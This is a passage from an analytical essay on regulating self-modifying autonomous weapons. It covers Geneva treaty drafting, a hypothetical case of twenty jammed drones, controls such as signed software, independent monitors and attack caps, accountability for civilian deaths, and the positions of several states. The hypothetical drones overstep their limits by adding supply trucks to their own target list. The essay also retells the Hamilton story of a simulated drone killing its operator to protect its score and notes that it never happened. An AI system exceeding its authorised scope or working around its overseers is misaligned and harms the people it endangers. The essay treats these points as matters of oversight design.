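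The final text did become weaker in other respects. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among them. The wording may change again, since states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

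Delegations also disagreed about how binding the clause and the measures listed beside it should be. Canada did not consider the measures existing or cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools for use where appropriate. But the ICRC said that an army needs all of them for any autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Norway praised the Chair for an introductory sentence that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may be useful diplomatically, but an engineer cannot tell from it whether a drone that can edit its own target list is permitted.

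### "Significantly", "material" and "authorized"

Without the word "significantly", the rule would forbid even harmless changes, such as a drone with a weak battery shortening its search by ten minutes.

When a mission's communications are jammed, only the weapon's software can determine which changes are significant. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its significance. In the twenty-drone case, the system added supply trucks to its target list with a couple of words, and changing a few digits would have sent it across a border. In January 2026, according to Acheson, some observers raised concerns about the word "significant".

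When presenting the draft of 3 September, the Chair explained that he now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning. In law, a fact is usually material if it could have changed somebody's decision. A possible test is therefore whether the commander would have objected to the change. The commander would be unlikely to object to a search that ended ten minutes early, but might well object to attacks on supply trucks. This test is better than asking how large the change was, but the software in the air still can't apply it reliably. A rule that the weapon may tighten its limits but never loosen them would not require this judgement.

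Israel wanted to forbid only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL". It argued that lawful updates can take place within legal and technical constraints that people set beforehand, without anyone taking part in real time. The example of the weak battery supports this. But IHL already forbids unlawful attacks, so Israel's wording would add little. It would also let the system add supply trucks to its target list as long as they turned out to be lawful targets, and nobody would know whether they were until afterwards. Israel's concern doesn't seem to require the new wording, because if a person has approved a range of settings in advance, a modification within that range is arguably already "authorized by a human".

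China had a different objection, fearing that the clause would freeze a weapon's parameters after activation and so amount to constant human control. On its face, though, the Chair's wording still allowed people to change the parameters or authorise a change.

A bigger weakness is that the wording doesn't specify when a person must give the authorisation or how detailed it must be. Neither delegation raised this in these speeches. A commander could sign an order before take-off that authorises "any changes needed to disable the air defences", and the system could then add supply trucks to its targets under that order.

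Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, gave its own interpretation of 36(d) shortly before the Group adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript, it understands that 36(d) "does not preclude autonomous functions performed within mission parameters" that a person has authorised beforehand, including self-protection and navigation. It added that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The Chair agreed to put the statement on the record, and no other delegation replied before he suspended the meeting, but Türkiye's reading doesn't bind anyone else.

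Most of it is reasonable. A drone that flies around a hill or dodges a missile hasn't changed its mission. Self-protection is less clear, because a drone can also protect itself by attacking the gun firing at it. If anti-aircraft guns are not on the target list, that attack falls outside the authorised parameters, so 36(d) does not permit it even on Türkiye's reading. That reading is stricter than the commander's blanket order, because it covers only what a weapon does within its parameters, not changes to them.

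### Is a recognition routine a mission parameter?

In the twenty-drone case, adding supply trucks to the target list changed a mission parameter under any interpretation of the term. It is less clear whether the new recognition routine also changed one.

A lawyer for the army could argue that the routine did not change the mission, because the commander's limits on target types, area and time stayed the same. On this view, recognition software is a means of carrying out the order, like a better lens. If every improvement in recognition counted as a new mission parameter, a drone could not adjust to fog.

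The opposing argument is that the routine in effect added cranes to the list, because the word "launcher" has no effect until software decides which objects it applies to. The drafts offer some support for this. Human Rights Watch's summary of the July version mentions "target and mission parameters", which could well include the features by which a sensor recognises a target. The December draft also mentioned real-time machine learning. That phrase would have had little purpose if only the list counted, because learning in flight usually changes a recognition model and rarely a typed list.

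The second argument is stronger, but it rests on drafts, and a government that preferred the first could defend it in good faith. A future text could settle the matter by defining mission parameters to include the criteria a system uses to recognise targets. Engineers could then test whether the weapon would now attack anything that the approved version would have left alone. A weapon fitted with a better lens could also fail this test, but in that case someone should review the results before the drones attack.

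The adopted description of an autonomous weapon raises a similar problem. The Chair recorded the understanding that it depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A drone that now needs a person to mark its target, but could write itself a search function, is arguably already capable of finding targets on its own. A state could equally claim that the drone lacks this capability until it has written the function.

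### Locks, separate limits and monitors

Engineers can enforce control before diplomats agree on a definition. The simplest method is to let a drone run only approved software. Before the flight, engineers calculate a short fingerprint of the software and sign it with a secret digital key. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered a single character. The drone's computer checks both the fingerprint and the signature, and won't start if they don't match. Because the key stays at the base, the drone cannot sign software it has written itself.

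A digital signature on the drone's software has to cover the recognition model's parameters as well as the code, or the drone could run its approved program with a different model. A check at start-up also misses later changes in the computer's memory, so the hardware has to block such changes or repeat the check in flight. A planner that sends new instructions to the vehicles, as Scout AI's Fury does, can change what they do without altering any signed file. The drawback of locking the software completely is that the drone can't adapt to a disguise the enemy has only just invented.

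Another method lets the software change itself but prevents it from changing the limits. A small separate computer holds the target list, the boundary and the end time, and the warhead cannot arm unless this computer authorizes it. The main computer can send it requests but has no connection through which to alter the limits. This works well for time, and for area as long as the drone's position data is accurate. If the enemy sends false satellite signals, the drone may calculate that it is in the valley when it is over the next town. The target list is the least reliable limit, because the separate computer usually has to rely on the main computer's identification of an object as a launcher.

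An independent monitor with its own camera and recognition model could check targets for itself and overrule the main software. Some American F-16 fighters carry a similar system, which calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot doesn't react, takes over and pulls up. It has saved several pilots. But nobody can write a formula for whether a truck is civilian, as they can for an aircraft's height above the ground.

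A monitor for target recognition needs a trained model, and its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the main one. Suppose the main model wrongly marks 1 civilian vehicle in 100 as a launcher, and the monitor overlooks 1 in 10 such mistakes. If the two fail independently, the drone attacks 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000. If both learned from the same pictures, and none showed a crane, the monitor may miss every case in which the main model mistakes a crane for a launcher, and the error rate could stay close to 1 in 100. It would be better to train the two models on different pictures, or to have one use heat and the other visible light.

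A cap on the number of attacks can limit the harm from a fault that nobody foresaw. If the drones must stop after ten attacks until a person lets them continue, a faulty routine could cause at most ten wrong attacks before they stop. The December draft listed the number of engagements among the things to limit, but the Chair's suggestions in the final session left it out. In the debate recorded by the United Nations, Denmark welcomed the omission, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway called such a cap a very practical way to keep a weapon's results in line with what the commander intended before activation. The case for a cap is even stronger for a weapon that may be running different software by its fifth attack.

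Logs and a return to an earlier version are useful after something has gone wrong. A good log would contain each version of the software, the time it came into use, and the pictures that led to each attack. Investigators could then establish that the routine was to blame for the crane. But a log is lost with the drone unless another drone holds a copy, and it is unreliable if the system can edit it. The final Geneva text offers little help, since according to Human Rights Watch it does not mention traceability, predictability, reliability or explainability. At least some of these were removed very late. According to another United Nations transcript, on the afternoon of 3 September Peru was still welcoming the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability, and Chile regretted only the treatment of explainability.

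A drone can easily return to an earlier version if it keeps a locked copy of the approved software, but somebody or something has to notice the fault first. That would be hard in the twenty-drone case, because the system's own records would show a series of successful strikes on launchers. The old version would also fail to recognize the disguised launchers again, so a commander under fire might hesitate to restore it.

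### Stopping a weapon that has lost contact

Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in a timely manner or can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The obvious way to stop a weapon is by radio command, but jamming can block the signal. Even with a good link, the command can come too late. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, but also that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can still call off an attack after a person no longer can. This is much less of an advantage if the weapon has changed its software since people tested it.

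In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations at the US Air Force, told a much-repeated story at a conference in London. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but an operator sometimes forbade an attack. The drone killed the operator because these orders lowered its score. When its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send the orders.

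Many news outlets reported Hamilton's story as a test result, but it never happened, even in a simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he considered the outcome plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but it illustrates the real design mistake of rewarding a system only for destroyed targets and sending the stop command through the same software. A separate receiver that cuts power to the warhead would be safer. The broader concern is also real, since OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents under test in 2026 had acted outside their authorised scope.

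Designers also have to choose what a drone does when its communications link fails. If it returns to base, the enemy can defeat a whole fleet with a jammer. If it carries on as before, nobody can stop it. It could also carry on for a set time without changing the software or limits it had when it lost contact. The enemy might then try to outlast the timer, but the commander would know which software and limits the drone was using. The drone should not blow itself up when the timer runs out, because it might be above a school.

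Much of the argument in Geneva was about whether people must be able to step in throughout a mission. Ireland proposed that they "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control and gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving a person no time to intervene. Norway took the proposal to mean only that if the law requires a new judgement at some point, for instance because circumstances have changed, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then. The ICRC said that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in the particular attack.

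In March, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Pakistan's reply to arguments of this sort drew a useful distinction between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is the ability to act. A commander can choose the area carefully, read the test results and launch in good faith, then learn an hour later that the trucks in the valley carry food. If he can't contact the drones, he can't call off the attack, however careful he was. If the drones can reprogram themselves, he may also have reviewed tests of software they no longer use.

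### What would have stopped the twenty drones

The table shows how each arrangement would have affected the two changes in the twenty-drone case, assuming that jamming lasts for the whole mission and that the arrangement works.

| Arrangement | New recognition routine | Supply trucks on the target list |
|---|---|---|
| Officer approves each attack | Impossible under jamming | Impossible under jamming |
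| Signed software, locked in flight | Stopped | Stopped if the signature also covers the list |
| Limits on a separate computer | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Monitor with its own recognition model | Attacks on cranes stopped if the monitor can recognise cranes | Stopped only if the monitor also holds the original list |
| Cap of ten attacks for the whole mission | Damage limited | Damage limited |
| Log | Visible afterwards if a drone or a copy survives | Visible afterwards if a drone or a copy survives |
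| Return to the earlier version | Reversed once somebody notices | Reversed if the earlier version includes the list |
| Stop command by radio | Does not arrive | Does not arrive |
| Return to base after six hours without contact | Never happens | Never happens |

Keeping human control over the target list, including whether supply trucks are on it, is the easier problem. The list is short, people can write it before take-off, and there is no good engineering reason to let the code-writing model edit it.

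The change to the recognition routine is a harder case because the new version found launchers that the old model missed. The only arrangements that reliably prevent such a change also stop the drones from adapting at all, or bring them home before they need to adapt. A six-hour limit would have ended the mission before the evening when one of the drones filmed the disguised launcher.

A designer could let the system write the routine and use it to search, but not to attack. The drones would record every truck with steel legs and a warm rear, and one would fly out of the jammed area to deliver the pictures. An officer at headquarters would then have to work out which of forty suspicious vehicles were cranes. The separate computer would still have to identify which routine had found a target, so the approved model would need its own protected connection to that computer.

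## Legal status and responsibility when the machine wrote the code

Suppose the army in the twenty-drone case used none of these arrangements. On the second day, after the system has added supply trucks to its target list, a drone destroys a truck belonging to the civilian haulage company and kills the eleven villagers who were hiding under its tarpaulin to escape the fighting. No person chose that truck, decided to attack trucks in general, or wrote the code that made them targets.

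### Weapon, combatant or agent?

Under existing law, the drone is a weapon, however much of its own software it has written. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The draft also describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components. The AI model that wrote the new code would be one of those components.

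The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, argues that autonomous systems fit badly into the category of weapons. Unlike an arrow, which is a passive tool, an autonomous system analyses information and reaches decisions. It may also be only a platform for the missile that does the damage. Liu places such systems somewhere between weapons and combatants. His point about decisions applies both to a large drone like the American Predator and to a loitering munition like the V2U, but his point about platforms applies only to the Predator, because the V2U itself explodes.

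Calling the whole system a weapon can also leave a gap in the legal review. Liu quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey's account of how American military lawyers first approved the Predator for surveillance. When the air force later armed it with Hellfire missiles, the lawyers decided the combination needed no review because they had already approved the aircraft and the missile separately. An army could reason the same way about an approved drone and an approved code-writing model, although the danger comes from combining them.

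Germany's military manual defines combatants as persons who may take a direct part in hostilities. The word "persons" excludes autonomous drones, which would otherwise come close to meeting the definition. If drones were combatants, captured ones would be prisoners of war, whom the captor must treat humanely and release when the fighting ends. Ukrainian intelligence, which took captured V2Us apart and published a list of their components, would instead have had to keep them intact and eventually return them to Russia.

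Liu recounts that Iraqi soldiers surrendered to a remotely controlled American drone in the first Gulf War, which worked because people were watching its video. Legally, he notes, soldiers surrender to opposing combatants and not to their weapons. Making an autonomous drone a combatant would remove this legal obstacle, but surrender would be no easier because the software would still have to recognise it. Liu declines to treat autonomous systems as combatants because of the "profound implications" for IHL.

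A state could instead make the drone a legal agent with duties of its own, rather like a company. But unlike a company, a drone has no assets, so it could not pay damages to the villagers' families, and the army and its suppliers could blame the drone. The International Criminal Court could not try the drone either, because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, covers only natural persons, meaning human beings.

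The Geneva draft rules out this kind of blame-shifting by stating that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which disputes much else in the draft, welcomed that sentence in *Box V* (2026). The draft isn't law yet, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have yet to recommend whether the planned instrument should be binding. The rule also doesn't guarantee that there will be a person who can be held responsible.

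### Sparrow's argument and its critics

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom a court should try, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

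1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills.
2. The designers of a truly autonomous weapon cannot fairly answer for its choices, because they could neither control nor predict them.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because the orders influenced those choices without determining them.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
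5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap", which Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, for a situation in which someone seems to have suffered a wrong but no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone answering for it. He says the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that freak accidents happen in any war, but he objects to a type of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

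He compares the weapon's designers to the parents of a grown-up child, who are no longer responsible for what the child does. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but he thinks it is less fair to blame the officer the more the weapon really chooses its own targets. He argues that punishing the machine would require it to suffer in a way that people could pity. If it could suffer like that, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

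Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". The families would then have a general who must explain the attack and perhaps resign. But this arrangement seems unsuitable for criminal punishment, because a court should not send people to prison for acts they neither committed nor foresaw, even if they volunteered.

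Sparrow himself makes an exception to the premise about designers, since he thinks they are to blame if they were negligent. But the weakest premise is that nobody else could be responsible, because it leaves out the state. A state can apologise, pay compensation and withdraw a weapon without any official being guilty of a crime. Sparrow could answer that families who receive compensation still don't know who decided what. That is true, but it is a better argument for a proper investigation than for a ban.

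*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the same journal, claims that arguments like Sparrow's presuppose something incoherent. His weapon does look suspicious, because it has to make enough of its own decisions to excuse the people around it, but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow's best defence is a comparison with child soldiers, who make real choices but are not fully responsible for them, and whom their officers do not fully control.

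However, recruiting children under 15 is a war crime, and a prosecutor can charge the recruiter without showing that he foresaw any particular killing. If the comparison with child soldiers holds, it suggests focusing less on the drone's decision to attack the truck than on the earlier decision to release a drone that could change its own target list.

### What changes when the drone writes the routine

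Sparrow's argument about designers already depended on the system being able to learn. He wrote that a system that learns from experience may make choices that reflect its experience more than its initial programming. This describes the twenty drones rather well, because the supplier's engineers never saw the new recognition routine or the new target list, but it hardly describes a drone with fixed parameters, whose developers trained the model and could test it.

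Although those engineers could not have foreseen that the system would add supply trucks, they could have foreseen that a system free to edit its target list would eventually add something it shouldn't, and they could have locked the file. The case against them for that particular line of code is therefore weaker than if they had written it themselves, but they are still answerable for letting the machine write it.

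The commander's responsibility depends heavily on what the supplier and the army told her. If the handbook says that the drones may improve their recognition of the two listed categories, and they then add a third, she has a better excuse than the artillery officer, who knows what a shell can do. If the handbook says that the system may change anything, she accepted that risk when she launched the drones.

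Writing its own code does not make a machine punishable. Claude wrote half a million lines of Bun, but nobody can punish it for the 19 known faults. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* questions whether the lack of a suitable person to punish is a good objection to autonomous weapons. An article from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, compares a weapon's "decision" to kill with a computer's "decision" to freeze and lose a document.

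The twenty drones also differ from Sparrow's aircraft, which had registered that its victims had surrendered. The drones had not detected the villagers under the tarpaulin. Sparrow says that if autonomy means only that a weapon is sometimes unpredictable, the comparison with artillery may be close enough, and on that view the commander is responsible.

In practice, machine-written code may make it harder to gather evidence than to judge moral responsibility. A court could ask a programmer why they had typed "supply trucks" as a target, but when the drone wrote the code, there is no author to question, and the altered software may be lost with the drone.

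### Could a court convict anyone?

Under the Rome Statute, it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch one knowing that it will do clearly excessive harm to them. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a consequence, such as the villagers' deaths, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Judges at the Court have generally taken this to mean near certainty. The officer who launched the drones expected them to attack launchers and radars, so a charge under this standard would almost certainly fail.

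Some other courts would accept recklessness, meaning that a person sees a risk and accepts it. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, explains in *War Torts* (2016) that war crimes usually require a wilful act, which can include a reckless one. If the system had added buses to its target list during an exercise, and the officer had read the report and launched anyway without locking the file, a prosecutor could make a serious case. Without that report, the officer could say that the possibility never occurred to her. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) likewise argues that the less predictably a learning weapon behaves, the harder it is to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness.

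The other route is command responsibility, which punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It owes much to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission sentenced to death although no direct evidence linked him to his troops' atrocities. Later courts rejected the idea that commanders are automatically guilty of their troops' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable only if he or she had effective command and control of the forces, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

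The "should have known" standard can cover a careless commander, but only if someone under her command committed a crime. As Crootof points out, an autonomous weapon cannot commit one because it doesn't act wilfully. If the launching officer committed no crime either, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for. Her effective control is also doubtful, since nobody can punish a drone and jamming prevented her from calling it back.

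The prosecutor would also need to show that the commander had some warning. Human Rights Watch (2015) asked in *Mind the Gap* whether one robot's unlawful act would count as a warning about every robot with the same programming. The same question arises for a single self-programming drone, because its code may change between attacks. A defence lawyer would argue that Monday's attack on a crane came from an earlier version of the software and was no warning about Tuesday's attack. A court should reject this argument if the same unrestricted ability to rewrite targeting software caused both attacks, because Monday's attack was a warning about that ability.

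Some lawyers want negligence to be enough for criminal liability. Geoffrey Corn, for example, proposes "procurement responsibility", under which officials who acquire a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures of its legal review. Crootof objects that fatal accidents are so common in war that a negligence standard would make nearly every commander a war criminal, and that prosecutors would then bring either no cases or only the politically convenient ones. She also doubts that states could confine the rule to autonomous weapons, since a careless bombing can kill just as many people.

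She has a strong case against punishing ordinary carelessness as a war crime. Her objection is less convincing when an officer has broken a specific rule, such as an order to lock the target list, and states can often punish that breach already under their own military law. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols, culpable negligence deserves at least disciplinary sanctions. American military law goes further and treats some negligent killings as crimes. The officer could therefore face a court martial at home even if no international court could convict her.

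### Claims against the state and the supplier

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone in them is guilty of a crime. Additional Protocol I refers to acts by "persons forming part of its armed forces". A drone is not a person, but the people who launched it are part of those forces, so the state is still responsible. Crootof concludes that the drone's acts are attributable to the state that fields it, whether one compares the drone to a rifle or to a soldier.

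Proving that the state broke a rule is harder. Killing civilians by mistake may not violate IHL if the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target. The state will argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack on the truck. The families' best reply is that the army launched a weapon that could add categories of target while nobody could check them, and neglected the simple precaution of locking one file. They could make this argument without showing that anyone foresaw the attack on the truck. If the army had never reviewed the system's ability to rewrite its targets, the families could also claim a breach of Article 36, though the state would hold the review file.

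The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and only if both accept its jurisdiction. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard, 66 of them children. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, though the US Navy's investigation put most of the blame on the crew. Iran brought a case to the Court, but the United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting fault, and the navy never publicly punished anyone.

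Relatives of the passengers also sued the companies that built Aegis. An American appeals court dismissed their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that the immunity for combat activities protected the suppliers as well as the government. A 1988 Supreme Court decision also protects an American military supplier from liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about.

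Machine-written code weakens that defence somewhat, because nobody approved a specification that included supply trucks. But the supplier could answer that the government ordered a system that adapts its targeting and received one. A court would have to decide whether "adapts" is a reasonably precise specification, and it probably should not accept it as one, at least for a target list.

Where no such immunity applies, the families would face an easier legal test than a prosecutor. A post on the legal website Rethinking SLIC notes that civil claims do not require the criminal mental element. The families would have to show that the supplier was careless or that its product was defective, and a target list that the code-writing model could edit could well count as a defect. The claim could fail if the supplier had delivered the list locked and the army unlocked it. If different companies built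 the aircraft, the recognition model and the code-writing model, each would blame the other two.

A supplier could also argue that its product was not defective when sold. A 2024 European Union directive makes this harder by requiring courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects whether it is defective. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It is doubtful that war victims outside the EU could rely on it.

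### Paying without proof of fault

Crootof proposes that criminal law should still deal with people who acted intentionally or recklessly, but that states should also pay for serious violations of IHL by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody had been careless. This is strict liability, which many countries apply to dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. If an accident happens despite every reasonable precaution, strict liability makes whoever chose the activity pay for losses that a negligence rule would leave with the victims.

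Strict liability would also give a state a reason to use the weapon less often. Suppose one mission in 200 kills civilians and compensation averages $2 million. The expected compensation is then $10,000 per mission. Under a negligence rule, a state that takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many missions it flies. Under strict liability, it has to consider whether each mission is worth another $10,000. A locked file that halves the risk would save it an average of $5,000 per mission.

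She also thinks states object more to being blamed than to paying. The United States offered compensation for Flight 655 shortly after the attack, and between 2001 and early 2007 it voluntarily paid about $32 million to civilian victims and their families in Afghanistan and Iraq.

The 2016 proposal covers only serious violations, so the state could still argue that hitting the truck was an honest mistake and broke no rule. Crootof (2022), an article with the same title, proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts. Under that version, the families would mainly have to show that the state's drone hit the truck.

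Even that may be difficult when both armies fly similar drones with the same commercial parts. If only autonomous weapons carried strict liability, a state might also deny that its weapon was acting autonomously, or switch to a less accurate bomb to avoid that liability. Crootof's own argument against special negligence rules applies here too, since a child killed by an ordinary shell has the same claim to compensation as one killed by an autonomous weapon. The 2022 version avoids this unfairness by covering armed conflict generally. It would also cost far more, so the states with the largest armies are less likely to accept it.

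A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof accepts the distinction behind this worry, that tort law puts a price on conduct while criminal law prohibits it, and she proposes using both. This works only if prosecutors can still find out who acted recklessly, and a government that has already paid may have little interest in helping them.

### Who released the change?

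Nearly all these claims depend on records that the army or the supplier would have to keep. Investigators of the truck attack would need at least the following.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Each version of the code and parameters, with the time it came into use | Which software attacked the truck |
| The AI model, instructions and recordings behind each change | Why the system added supply trucks |
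| The files that the system could edit, and who gave it access | Who made the change possible |
| The tests before release and their results | Which faults were visible beforehand |
| The person who released the change, or the automatic rule and its author | Who released the change, or let the system do so |
| Earlier incident reports, and who opened them | What the officer and the commander knew |
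| Messages to and from headquarters | Whether anyone could have intervened |
| Specifications, warnings and changes made after delivery | Whether the fault lay with the supplier or the army |

The entry for the supply trucks would not name a person. It might show only that a program installed the change because the change had passed an automatic test. Investigators would then have to find out who wrote the rule that allowed this, who decided that it could apply to the target list, and who approved the system for use with those settings. These may be three people in two organisations who did not know about each other's decisions.

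A digital signature can help identify who released a version of the code, but only if that person alone controls the key. If the drones carry the key, the signature shows only that one of their computers used it, and if a unit shares a password, the signature shows only that someone in the unit was logged in.

Records can also contradict witnesses. Crew members aboard the *Vincennes* reported that the airliner was descending toward the ship, but the Aegis recordings showed that it was climbing. Without the recordings, investigators might have believed the crew.

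The Geneva draft would require states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. It doesn't specify which records they must keep, and "internal" means that the army would be investigating itself, so the families might never see the file. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar difficulty in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. A state's exclusive control of its own territory often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, so the Court held that the victim may rely more freely on inference. The ruling was about control of territory, not records, but a future agreement could apply similar reasoning and presume that a state released any change for which it can't produce the records. If an army lost its only log along with the drone, it would then have to explain why it hadn't kept a copy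 on the other nineteen drones.

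## What governments and AI suppliers accept

The states that keep the records would have to consent to a presumption against any state that can't produce them, and several of the largest military powers oppose any new binding rule. Governments have also said much less about weapons that change themselves than about weapons that choose their own targets.

### China's five features

China was early to treat self-modification as a mark of an unacceptable weapon. Its 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks lists five features of lethal autonomous weapons, and its 2022 paper uses the same list to describe "unacceptable" ones. The last is "evolution", meaning the weapon learns from its surroundings and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

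On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. The table shows how these features apply to a simple anti-personnel mine and to the twenty-drone case.

| Feature | Anti-personnel mine | Twenty drones |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the whole task | Yes | Arguably, once jamming starts |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes | Only while the jamming lasts |
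| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | Yes | No |
| Evolution | No | Yes |

The definition excludes the mine, which never learns, and the drones, which look for particular kinds of target. Its last two features, indiscriminate effect and learning, rarely occur together, because a weapon that learns, for example to recognise launchers under tarpaulins, is supposed to become more selective, even if it sometimes mistakes a crane for a launcher.

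An army could neither aim nor switch off a weapon with all five features, so it would have little use for one, and IHL already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A ban on such weapons would therefore prohibit almost nothing that anyone wants to build. But if any one feature were enough to make a weapon unacceptable, every rifle would be unacceptable because it is lethal.

The 2022 paper also describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and which people must be able to suspend at any time. The jammed drones don't meet this description either, so they fit neither of China's two categories and no clear rule covers them.

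"Exceeding human expectations" is also hard to apply. The designers of the twenty drones expected the system to write new recognition routines, but they did not expect one that attacks cranes. Whether the system exceeded their expectations depends on how specific those expectations had to be.

In April 2018, China said it would support a short protocol against using fully autonomous weapons, but not against developing them. A state that builds such weapons has an interest in a ban that doesn't affect its own. The papers don't prove that this was China's motive, and its position could also have been a starting point for negotiation.

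China's statements in 2026 were less strict about self-modification. China objected to the clause on mission parameters, which would have restricted weapons that expand their own functions. A week later, according to a United Nations transcript, it welcomed the experts' report and supported further rules within the CCW, without mentioning learning or evolution. No newer Chinese paper seems to have replaced the five features.

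### The United States

The United States expects some military AI to change while in use. Its 2023 Political Declaration on military AI says states should ensure, for example through monitoring, that the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" systems have not degraded. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, including the United Kingdom and Ukraine.

The declaration doesn't require a person to approve each change. In the twenty-drone case, the geofence and the self-destruct mechanism could have worked perfectly on the second day while the target list grew. The army could then claim to have met the standard, unless it counted the list as a safety feature.

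American policy also allows a weapon to choose its own targets if people exercise what Directive 3000.09 calls appropriate judgement. In Geneva, the American delegation argues that existing law applies to these weapons and that states should clarify how. It has long said that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. That is plausible if testers have measured the weapon's accuracy, but it does not justify letting the weapon reprogram itself afterwards.

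The United States accepts that the question of self-modification is unresolved. In the United Nations transcript, it lists "when and how modifications of the systems should be reviewed" among the topics on which the experts ran out of time. It proposes specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Ireland told the same meeting that the Chair's June draft had required legal reviews after modification and that the final text did not. Lack of time was therefore not the only problem, because the experts had a draft provision and dropped it.

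The United States prefers open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines to treaty negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). In 2023 it voted for a UN resolution that asked the Secretary-General for a report on autonomous weapons, but in October 2026 it voted against a stronger one that called for negotiations.

### Russia, Israel, India and Türkiye

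Russia told the September meeting that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. It considers IHL sufficient and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. It accepts human control as an important way to comply with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. A state could then count even a blanket order before launch as control. Russia didn't mention self-modification.

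In the debate on mission parameters, Israel was more specific and accepted changes made by the weapon itself as long as they don't violate IHL. In its September statement, Israel did not mention the subject and stressed that the experts' report does not prejudge the nature of any future instrument. Israel has exported the Harpy for decades, so it has a commercial as well as a military interest in keeping target selection lawful.

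India told the meeting that a future framework should not impede legitimate development or stigmatise new technology, and it asked for more time to deliberate. It also wants states to discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home. It didn't say whether a weapon may change its own software.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' report but rejects a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, it also insisted that the report not require states to share source code or training data. Its drone makers have good commercial reasons to keep these secret, but investigators of an attack might need them.

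### Ukraine and the British debate

Russian jamming gives Ukraine more reason than most countries to want autonomous drones. Yet LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the countries that in November supported a protocol or were open to one. Ukraine could consistently do both, because a protocol might permit autonomous attacks on tanks and prohibit only the riskiest weapons, and Ukraine could decline to join if Russia stayed out. Ukraine doesn't seem to have published its own position on weapons that change themselves, beyond endorsing the American declaration.

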